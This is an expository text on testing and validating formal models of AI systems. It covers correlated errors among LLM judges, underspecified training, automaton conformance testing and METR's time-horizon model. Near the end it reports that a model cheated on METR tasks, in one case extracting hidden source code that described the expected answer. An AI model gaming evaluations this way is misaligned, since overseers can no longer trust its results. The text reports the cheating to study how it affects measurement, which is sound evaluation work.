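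A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it depends on the same doubtful step. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of analysis to argue that DNA is the substance that changes one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified sample, and that the chemical tests of the day could have missed protein making up as much as 5% of it. The conclusion was right, but until someone had checked the purification, the six analyses supported it much less strongly than six independent ones would have. A shared assumption does not weaken the evidence if it is well established, like the optics of a microscope.

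Stegenga and Menon call evidence ontically independent if it relies on different materials, assumptions or theories. They argue that even this is not enough. In their example, a detective knows that half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood:

| Share of suspects with | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
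| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

The hair test result or the blood test result alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. Together they lower it to 33%, even though the two tests have nothing in common.

To rule this out, the evidence needs conditional probabilistic independence. Once we know whether the hypothesis H is true, one result must not help us predict the other:

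$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H),$$

and the same must hold if H is false. If each result also supports H on its own, the ratios multiply. Two clues that each favour La Jolla by 1.5 to 1 would then favour it by 2.25 to 1 together, whereas the detective's clues count 2 to 1 against it.

Stegenga and Menon admit that the murder case is contrived, and add that scientists can rarely tell whether their evidence meets this condition. A team testing an AI system is sometimes better placed, because it can test its instruments on thousands of cases with known answers and count how often the instruments fail on the same case.

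### Shared labels and shared simulators

Suppose a formal model forecasts that a language model will answer 95% of questions correctly, and the language model scores 95% on each of two benchmarks. Both benchmarks took their answers from the same older dataset, in which 4% of the answers are wrong. The language model actually answers 99% of the questions correctly but loses four points to the wrong labels. The forecast therefore matches the benchmark scores but understates the language model's accuracy. A third benchmark with the same labels would also match the forecast. Checking 300 of the dataset's answers by hand would be far more informative, because it would turn up about a dozen errors.

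A similar problem arises when a team builds and tests a formal model in the same simulator. Cleaveland and colleagues tested their braking models on held-out runs, but those runs came from CARLA, the simulator they had also used to build the models. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to check whether their method recovers a rate of safe stops that they could measure. But if a simulator draws wet roads without glare, the network will detect parked cars too easily in both sets of runs. The formal model will then pass the test, even though a real car may brake too late in the rain.

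Recorded drives or trials on a closed track would be a better second source of evidence than another simulator, which helps only if it doesn't have the same fault as the first. Two development teams may well both leave out glare because it is hard to draw. The verified racing car's LiDAR problems came from reflections in its real surroundings, and two simulators that left these out would both have shown the car to be safe.

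### Judge models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other language models' answers, and the grades may then be used to build or test a formal model. A judge is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. If all the judges come from one family, a formal model that predicts the accuracy of another model in that family may match every judge's grades and still be too optimistic.

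Using judges from different model families helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, which was right 71.8% of the time.

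Some of these pairs were ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may only be a minority opinion. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Judges from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 across families. The two judges with the most correlated errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

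Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A separate panel of five small open models, each with two different prompts, provided as much as about 3.5.

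Independent sources are valuable only if they are accurate enough. Frontier models and small open models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, because the small judges made many more mistakes.

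A low average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference answers, choosing cases where judges that tend to favour a response because of its position had already voted for the rejected one. As they reversed more answers, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the panel's majority decisions became less accurate. A team should therefore check which judges fail together and on what, as well as the average correlation.

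A majority vote can't produce the right answer when most of the voters make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers, about 100 for the methods they tested. Those answers must not come from models related to the judges, so Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4o and Claude helped produce some of the answers. Hossain and colleagues also advise treating each case, rather than each vote, as one observation. When they compared two sets of responses on samples of 100 cases, the difference was statistically significant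 in 79% of samples if they counted all 1,000 votes separately, but in only 52% if they counted cases.

### When independent sources disagree

Suppose a simulator test shows that the formal model agrees with the network in fog, and a track test shows that it doesn't. The team should first check whether both tests measured the same thing. The simulator test may have compared single readings while the track test compared whole sequences, in which case both results could be right. The fog may also have been thicker on the track.

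If tests of the same thing disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the majority was right on 91% of the pairs where all nine agreed but on only 63% of the others, so a team with limited time should have people check the cases where the judges disagree.

One result for a formal model and one against it usually don't cancel out. Suppose, in Bovens and Hartmann's model, that a source has a probability r = 0.1 of being reliable, and that an unreliable source reports agreement with probability a = 0.2. One report of agreement and one of disagreement then favour agreement by 1.4 to 1, because an unreliable source mostly reports disagreement, which makes such a report weak evidence. If a is 0.8, as it might be for a lenient grader, the same two reports favour disagreement by 1.4 to 1.

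The team can learn how each instrument errs by calibrating it against a more reliable one, which Bovens and Hartmann treat as a strategy in its own right. For the lane-keeping vehicle, the team could survey a stretch of track, measure the car's true position and compare the network's errors there with its errors in a simulation of the same stretch. One well-calibrated source may deserve more trust than several that agree. Stegenga and Menon cite an argument that biologists came to reject the mesosome because they trusted one method more than the others, and that the number of methods in agreement mattered less.

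A team can easily blame an instrument just because it gave an unwelcome result. According to one historian, supporters of mesosomes explained away some conflicting early results as differences in experimental setup. A team that suspects the track test should say what went wrong with it and test that explanation separately. Until then, it should rely on the formal model only in conditions where both sources support it.

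## Rival models that pass the same tests

Early in an epidemic, while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people one patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this textbook model to show that early case counts determine the growth rate but not β or D individually. In an invented example, version A of the model has β = 0.3 and D = 10, and version B has β = 1.2 and D = 1. Both have a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early counts equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at once, which is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R with R = βD, is 30% in version A and 1.5% in version B.

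Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses without showing which is correct. Holding back some of the early counts as a test would not help, because both versions would pass. Even a fully independent second laboratory would not help if it counted the same early cases. Measuring how long a few patients stay infectious would settle the question, because the infectious period is ten days in one version and one day in the other. D'Amour and colleagues note that real forecasters add outside data of this kind.

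### Ruling out rivals

Paul Horwich, a philosopher, explained the value of varied evidence by the rival hypotheses it eliminates. Bayes' theorem shows how this works. If H is the hypothesis, R a rival and E the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}.$$

Test results favour a formal model over a rival only if they are less probable under the rival. Suppose a formal model gives TaxiNet a 5% chance of misreading any image, while a rival gives it a 5% chance at noon and a 40% chance at dusk. A million noon images would leave the odds between the two models unchanged, because both assign the same probability to every result at noon. Ten independent dusk images, all read correctly, would favour the first model by (0.95/0.60)^10, or about 99 to 1. Noon images from ten more airports wouldn't help distinguish these two models, but they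 could rule out a different rival in which the error rate depends on how each airport paints its markings.

More varied evidence can sometimes rule out less. Landes (2020) constructs such cases in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*. In one, a quantity lies between 0 and 3. One body of measurements places it between 0 and 0.1, and another, more spread out, places it between 0.86 and 1. The favoured hypothesis gives each result a probability of 6.6%, while one of its rivals gives the first 0.3% and the second 6.1%. The first result favours the hypothesis over this rival by about 20 to 1, while the more varied evidence barely favours it. Landes concludes that Horwich's approach justifies a general preference for varied evidence only within a narrow domain. This matters less for choosing test conditions, because a team can ask directly which rivals a new condition could rule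 out, without first measuring how varied its tests are.

Nobody can list every rival model. Landes suggests that Horwich could add a catch-all hypothesis, "all the others are false". This completes the list, but Bayes' theorem then requires the probability of a correct reading at dusk if all the named hypotheses were false, and nobody knows that probability. Drawing test conditions at random therefore remains useful, because it can expose a failure that nobody thought of.

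Norton (2022), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, is more optimistic about underdetermination. He argues that a tie between two theories is unstable, because a small advantage in evidence for one of them lets us establish further facts that enlarge the advantage. The facts of a mature science are so closely connected that a single mineral not made of atoms would upset chemistry and then quantum theory. The epidemic fits his account well, since doctors can supply the missing number. A trained network has fewer such connections to other knowledge. Optics limits what a camera can record at dusk, but no established science predicts how a network with a particular set of weights will respond to the picture.

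### Severe tests and loose models

The philosopher Deborah Mayo starts with the test rather than a list of rivals. She argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed a discrepancy had there been one. She calls such a test severe.

How severe a set of tests is depends on the size of the discrepancy it is meant to detect. Fifty-nine independent tests would very probably expose a disagreement rate of 5%, but they have only a 45% chance of exposing a rate of 1%. They are therefore a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 5%, but a poor one of the claim that it is below 1%.

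Under Mayo's requirement, a team doesn't have to justify prior probabilities, but it still has to decide which discrepancies to worry about. Its tests may have been unable to expose a discrepancy that it never considered.

Some models are so loose that no result could contradict them, so passing a test provides no evidence for them. An example is a lane-keeping model whose set contains every possible estimate. The model would be correct, because the network's estimate would always fall inside the set. But as with any set that is too large, the vehicle in the model could leave its lane, so the model couldn't be used to prove that the real vehicle is safe.

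Most loose models are less extreme, and a team can measure how loose they are by testing them against a system it knows is wrong. For the lane-keeping vehicle, it could pair each recorded estimate with the vehicle's true position in another, randomly chosen frame. If 98% of these mismatched estimates still fall inside the model's sets, 59 tests would have only about a 70% chance of exposing a network whose estimates were unrelated to the road. If half of them fall inside, 59 tests would almost certainly expose it. The check takes very little work because it reuses recordings the team already has.

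A family of models can also fail to give one precise prediction even when each member does, because several members may fit the same records equally well but predict different results in the next condition.

### Networks with equal accuracy

Neural networks that score almost the same on one test can score differently on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated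 ones. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a fault in the data, such as ink marks that doctors have drawn around the cancerous patches in skin photographs. The most accurate network trained on those photographs will use the ink, and every well-trained copy is likely to fail when the ink is missing. An underspecified process returns some copies that fail and some that don't, and you can't tell which are which from ordinary test scores. The team trained ten networks to find eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of them had nearly identical calibration curves for all four camera types in the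 training data, but markedly different ones for a fifth.

These experiments date from 2020, but newer systems have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. All six copies started from the same weights, so the random seed could mainly affect the order of the recordings and which connections training randomly switched off. On held-out audiobooks, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

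The usual error bars would not reveal this. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors in a separate dataset, the six copies differed by up to 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval, calculated by resampling the recordings for one copy, was only 1.76 points wide. More recordings would narrow that interval without making the copies any more alike. Training on 960 more varied hours reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups but did not remove it. Six copies are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but the gap between 0.04 and 8.57 is too large for that to matter much. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a related point about medical imaging. In its simulations, a claim that one network outperforms another needs stronger evidence once the variation between seeds is included.

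Validation of a formal model therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested. A formal model fitted to one of the six speech models' audiobook results would fit the other five's audiobook results almost as well, but it could be badly wrong about most of them on Common Voice. When Boeing retrains TaxiNet, the new network needs its own table of errors and tests in the dark, even if its overall accuracy has not changed.

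### Good predictions from a wrong model

Scientists also fit flexible models to a system to learn how it works. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, tested whether the model that predicts best is also the correct one. They studied brain cells, which fire brief electrical spikes at a rate that changes over time. In their models, a hidden quantity moves like a ball on a hilly landscape, pushed by noise, and its position sets the firing rate. Valleys are states in which the activity tends to stay.

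The researchers generated artificial spikes from a landscape they had chosen, then had an optimisation program recover the landscape from the spikes alone. The program found roughly the right shape early on. As it continued, it added features missing from the original, but its accuracy in predicting held-out spikes stayed almost level over a long series of different landscapes. Choosing the landscape that predicted best sometimes gave the correct one and sometimes one with false features, because the held-out spikes also contained random noise.

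Genkin and Engel replaced prediction with a test of consistency. They split the data into halves, fitted a series of landscapes to each half and compared landscapes of equal complexity. Real features should appear in both halves, while features that come from noise should differ. The method selects the landscapes at the complexity where the two series begin to diverge. On artificial data it recovered the correct shape. On recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys it found two valleys, which suggests that the cells switch between two states instead of fluctuating around one. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* later used the same approach. However, a flaw in the recording equipment would affect both halves of the data and so would look like a real feature.

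A false valley could seriously mislead someone who wants to know what a drug would do to the cells, though it does no harm if the goal is only to predict more spikes under the same conditions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, report a comparable result for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws until it could predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Newtonian mechanics, used as a formal model of the network, would therefore have agreed closely with it in every such test. They then trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at points along its path, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit these predictions found nonsensical laws of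 gravity that differed between parts of the data.

Further training alters a network, so bad force predictions do not show which calculation the network used to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues would answer that they are interested in how a network extends what it has learned to new tasks, since people often use such networks that way. The force test is relevant to that question, and accurate orbit predictions could not replace it.

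### When finite tests settle the matter

For one class of systems, a finite set of tests can rule out every rival. The system must be a deterministic finite automaton, which has finitely many states and always responds to the same input in the same state with the same output and next state. Here is an invented device with two buttons:

| State | Press a | Press b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent, go to 2 | Dark, stay in 1 |
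| 2 | Beep, go to 3 | Dark, stay in 2 |
| 3 | Silent, go to 1 | Lamp lights, stay in 3 |

This table is the formal model. The real device is a sealed box, and the tester can only press its buttons, observe the results and reset it. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii each published in the 1970s, generates a list of tests for a chosen number k. If the box passes them all and has at most k more states than the model, it will respond exactly as the model does to every sequence of presses. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) stresses that this is a strong conclusion because there are infinitely many such sequences.

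As Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) explain in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, each test has three parts:

$$T = P \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

For each state of the model, P contains one sequence that leads to it. For this device, these sequences are no press, a, and aa. The middle part is any sequence of up to k + 1 presses. W contains sequences whose outputs distinguish the model's states. Here they are one press of a, which beeps only in state 2, and one press of b, which lights the lamp only in state 3.

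To prove this, suppose the box gives the right outputs when the tester follows each sequence in P with each sequence in W. Three different patterns of output have then occurred, so the box must have at least three states, and at most k are left to find. Each further press outwards from the three known states must reach at least one new state until none are left, so k presses are enough to reach them all. The tester then tries every transition with one more press from each state, and uses the sequences in W to check that it leads to the right state. Every state of the box therefore behaves like a state of the model and leads only to states that do the same, so the box and the model can never give different outputs.

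The number of tests grows quickly with k. A simple way to list them starts with the seven sequences that reach a state or take one step from it. The tester follows each with every sequence of up to k presses and then with a or b, which gives 7 × (2^(k+1) − 1) × 2 tests. Some of these are duplicates:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests listed | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 210 | 126 |
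| 10 | 28,658 | 16,382 |

Each extra state roughly doubles the work for two buttons, and would multiply it by about ten for ten buttons. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) also notes that, for complete test methods in general, the work grows much more slowly with the size of the model than with the number of extra states.

The result depends on the limit on extra states being correct. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes this number as a measure of "the uncertainty about the black-box under test". With k = 10, the longest test has 14 presses. A box that follows the model for 20 presses and then stops responding would pass all 16,382 tests. This is consistent with the theorem, because the box needs more than 13 states to count to 20.

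Engineers can sometimes use the hardware to justify the limit. A device with only four bits of memory has at most 16 states, 13 more than the model. The W-method then needs 131,070 tests, which take about two minutes at a thousand tests a second. Kruger and colleagues reduce the number further by leaving out inputs that seem to change nothing. For a small coffee machine, this cuts 112 tests to 12. The shorter list is complete only if those inputs are in fact irrelevant, which a tester cannot check without opening the machine.

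### Why neural networks lack a usable state limit

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) point out that such a network is a deterministic machine with possibly infinitely many states. On a real computer the number of states is finite, but a state vector of fifty 32-bit numbers can take 2^1600 values, a number with 482 digits. That limit is far too large to be useful for the W-method.

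A network may still behave like a much smaller machine, and Weiss and colleagues devised a way to look for one. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the network's classifications. A second procedure divides the network's state vectors into a few regions, which gives another, rough automaton. When the two automata classify a string differently, the network's classification shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* uses the string to correct it. Otherwise the second procedure divides the regions more finely.

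The method worked well on simple languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated ones, it recovered the exact automaton that had defined the training data. But Weiss and colleagues warn that the network and the proposed automaton may still differ even after the method stops finding disagreements between them. One run stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

The networks for balanced brackets were trained to accept strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that L* proposed handled brackets correctly up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. A test that stopped at depth 5 could therefore have found perfect agreement between a network and an automaton that failed at depth 6. No finite automaton can handle brackets at every depth, so none could have fully matched a network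 that had fully learned the rule. These networks had not fully learned it. The search found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the search found that the network also accepted "25" followed by ".net", with no @ sign. After about three minutes L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was little better than chance, and the search for a better one ran out of time. The perfect test scores gave no indication that a model of the network would need so many states, and it was still unclear how many more it would need. A random search found no errors in 400 seconds. In Mayo's terms it was a much less severe test,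 because it would probably have missed errors that were there.

Without a limit on states, a team can get a complete answer by limiting the length of the input. There are about two million strings of up to 20 zeros and ones, and a computer can compare the network with the automaton on all of them. This becomes impractical with larger alphabets. The email network reads 38 characters, which form about six quadrillion strings of length ten.

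## Models of language-model behaviour tested across many benchmarks

A language model can take prompts thousands of words long, so nobody can compare it with a formal model on every possible input. Researchers instead model its scores on benchmarks, which are standard collections of questions or tasks. Their formal models explain many scores with a few estimated abilities, and are useful if those abilities also predict how well the language model will do on other tasks.

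### From many scores to a few abilities

Psychologists use latent factor models to explain why people who do well on one test often do well on similar ones. If x lists a language model's scores on several benchmarks, a latent factor model assumes

$$x = L f + e.$$

Here f lists a smaller number of abilities, called factors. L gives how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e is an error specific to each benchmark, such as the effect of a confusing answer format. Nobody observes f directly, so a program uses the scores of many language models to find the L that best reproduces the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose a mathematics factor has a weight of 0.9 on an algebra benchmark and 0.1 on a history benchmark. A language model with one unit more of this factor should score 0.9 units higher on algebra but only 0.1 higher on history.

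Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, estimate abilities differently. A scaling law predicts a network's performance from its size or from the computation used to train it. Their observational version starts with principal components, which are weighted sums of the benchmark scores, chosen to keep as much as possible of the variation between language models. These sums, s, serve as the abilities. Two equations connect them to the score y on a new task and to the training computation c:

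$$y \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} s + \alpha), \qquad s \approx t_f \log c + v_f.$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Language models in the same family f, which differ mainly in size, share the values t_f and v_f. Some families turn computation into ability more efficiently than others, but the first equation assumes that two language models with the same abilities get the same score regardless of family.

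This assumption allowed Ruan and colleagues to use public results instead of training their own models. Across 77 language models from 21 families, three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. A law fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

Principal component analysis has no term for the error e. If some language models score badly on a benchmark because of its unusual answer format, the analysis counts this as a difference in ability.

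### Separating size from ability

Larger language models do better on almost everything, and this can mislead both methods. If we tested children of all ages on spelling and running, the results would correlate strongly, and a latent factor model might report a general ability that was really age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers have made this mistake with the size of language models, and proposes a structured capabilities model that includes size explicitly:

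$$x' = L f + e, \qquad f = w \log n + u.$$

In this equation, n is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), w is the effect of size on each ability, and u is the part of each ability that size does not explain. The scores x′ are rescaled because a language model near 50% on a two-option test may only be guessing, and one near 100% has little room to improve. Apart from constants for each test, the rescaling is x′ = log((x − c)/(1 − x)), where c is the score from guessing. With two options, a score of 75% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.4.

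Kearns fitted the model to the scores that 4,395 language models from a public leaderboard got on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as sarcasm, logical deduction and the position of shuffled objects. All versions of the model had five factors.

Including size had mixed effects on the fit. Three measures of how closely the model reproduces the correlations worsened slightly. One of them, RMSEA, rose from 0.062 to 0.068 (lower is better, and values up to about 0.10 are conventionally acceptable). Two other measures, AIC and BIC, improved. These measure how probable the model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, so their improvement shows mainly that size helps to predict scores.

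In a standard latent factor model of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and that including size explicitly shows that it was illusory. But a version with the rescaled scores and no size term gave almost the same division, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from the size term.

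### Predicting a benchmark the model has not seen

A close fit to known benchmarks is easy to obtain. With 19 abilities for 19 subtasks, principal components would reproduce every score exactly, even if the abilities meant nothing. Testing on a held-out benchmark can show that the estimated abilities predict poorly, and it is closer to what a user needs, which is to know how a language model will do on a new task.

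Kearns left out each subtask in turn and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask to estimate how those scores depended on the abilities, and tested the model's predictions of the top 20%. The errors below are mean squared errors on the rescaled scores, averaged over the 19 subtasks.

| Basis for the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
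| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that estimate abilities did better than size alone on all 19 subtasks, so scores on other subtasks clearly contain information that size does not. The difference between these two methods is much less certain, and Kearns reports that it is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The structured model won on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 18% of the time. One subtask, on the order of events in time, accounts for about 70% of the total difference in error.

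The test also covers a narrow domain. The omitted subtask always came from the same collection as the others and had the same multiple-choice format, which Kearns acknowledges as a limitation. Many of the 4,395 language models may be near-copies. An earlier study of the same leaderboard removed redundant entries and kept only 591 of 3,862. Success at predicting scores on an omitted BIG-Bench Hard subtask is therefore modest evidence about how well the abilities would predict, say, the quality of a written legal opinion.

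An accurate prediction may not show what the abilities are, because scores on two benchmarks would also predict each other if some language models had memorised leaked answers to both.

### How often benchmark articles defend what they measure

Construct validity is the degree to which test scores support a claim about the ability or trait they are said to measure. Part of the evidence for it comes from correlations. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other more strongly than either set does with scores on a history quiz. Otherwise they give no reason to infer mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after controlling for model size, so a high correlation between two mathematics tests would by itself be weak evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

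Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even by a generous standard that accepted, for example, an argument that a design captured users' intentions better. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others meant to measure something similar, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. At least 27.0% chose some questions because they were easy to obtain.

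These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The review also covers only articles from leading conferences, so it misses benchmarks that companies publish themselves. A formal model that uses scores from such benchmarks may still predict those scores well, even if nobody has established what the benchmarks measure.

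### The time horizon as a formal model

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the formal model behind it:

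$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve that compares a language model's ability with a question's difficulty, but difficulty is now measured by human working time. For example, if h = 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and β = 0.6, the predicted chance of success is 50% on a 12-hour task, about 60% on a six-hour task, 70% on a three-hour task and 80% on a task of about 1.2 hours.

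The curve describes an average over tasks and can be badly wrong about a single task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office could therefore use the 50% figure for planning if it gives an agent many different two-hour tasks, but not if it gives the agent the same task every morning.

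The shape of the curve also affects the estimate. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that every task under 15 minutes counted as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing these failures shortened the horizon because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and extend it further to the right.

METR compared several curves by leaving out one of about 80 families of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A version that gave all language models the same β did best, and several others were almost as accurate as the original. Reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Here again, rival models pass much the same tests, and they differ most near the end of the suite, where there are few tasks to distinguish them.

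In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 language models with a larger suite of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But both suites drew on the same three collections of tasks, so the suites are not independent.

### Where the long tasks run out

Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The formula gives a success rate for a 100-hour task, but the suite has no tasks long enough to check that prediction.

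Individual tasks can strongly affect horizon estimates near this limit. Excluding the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop comes from a handful of public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

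The model has been tested on a limited range of task types as well as task lengths. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead.

Newer evaluations have the same difficulty. METR (2026) used five tasks in its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Five demanding tasks can show a great deal about what a system can do, but by the earlier arithmetic, even passing five randomly chosen tasks would not rule out failure on up to 45% of similar ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research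 are also becoming harder to measure.

### When cheating counts as success

The formula predicts success, so someone has to define success. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made this unusually difficult. When METR (2026) tested it in June, its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

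| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard practice is to count an attempt as a failure if the system cheats. This suits an employer who wants to know how often the system will do the work as intended. It may underestimate what the system can do, because a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving these attempts out avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes mostly measures the ability to find flaws in the test.

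METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other systems, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and relied very little on the horizon model.

### A Markov chain from the network's own probabilities

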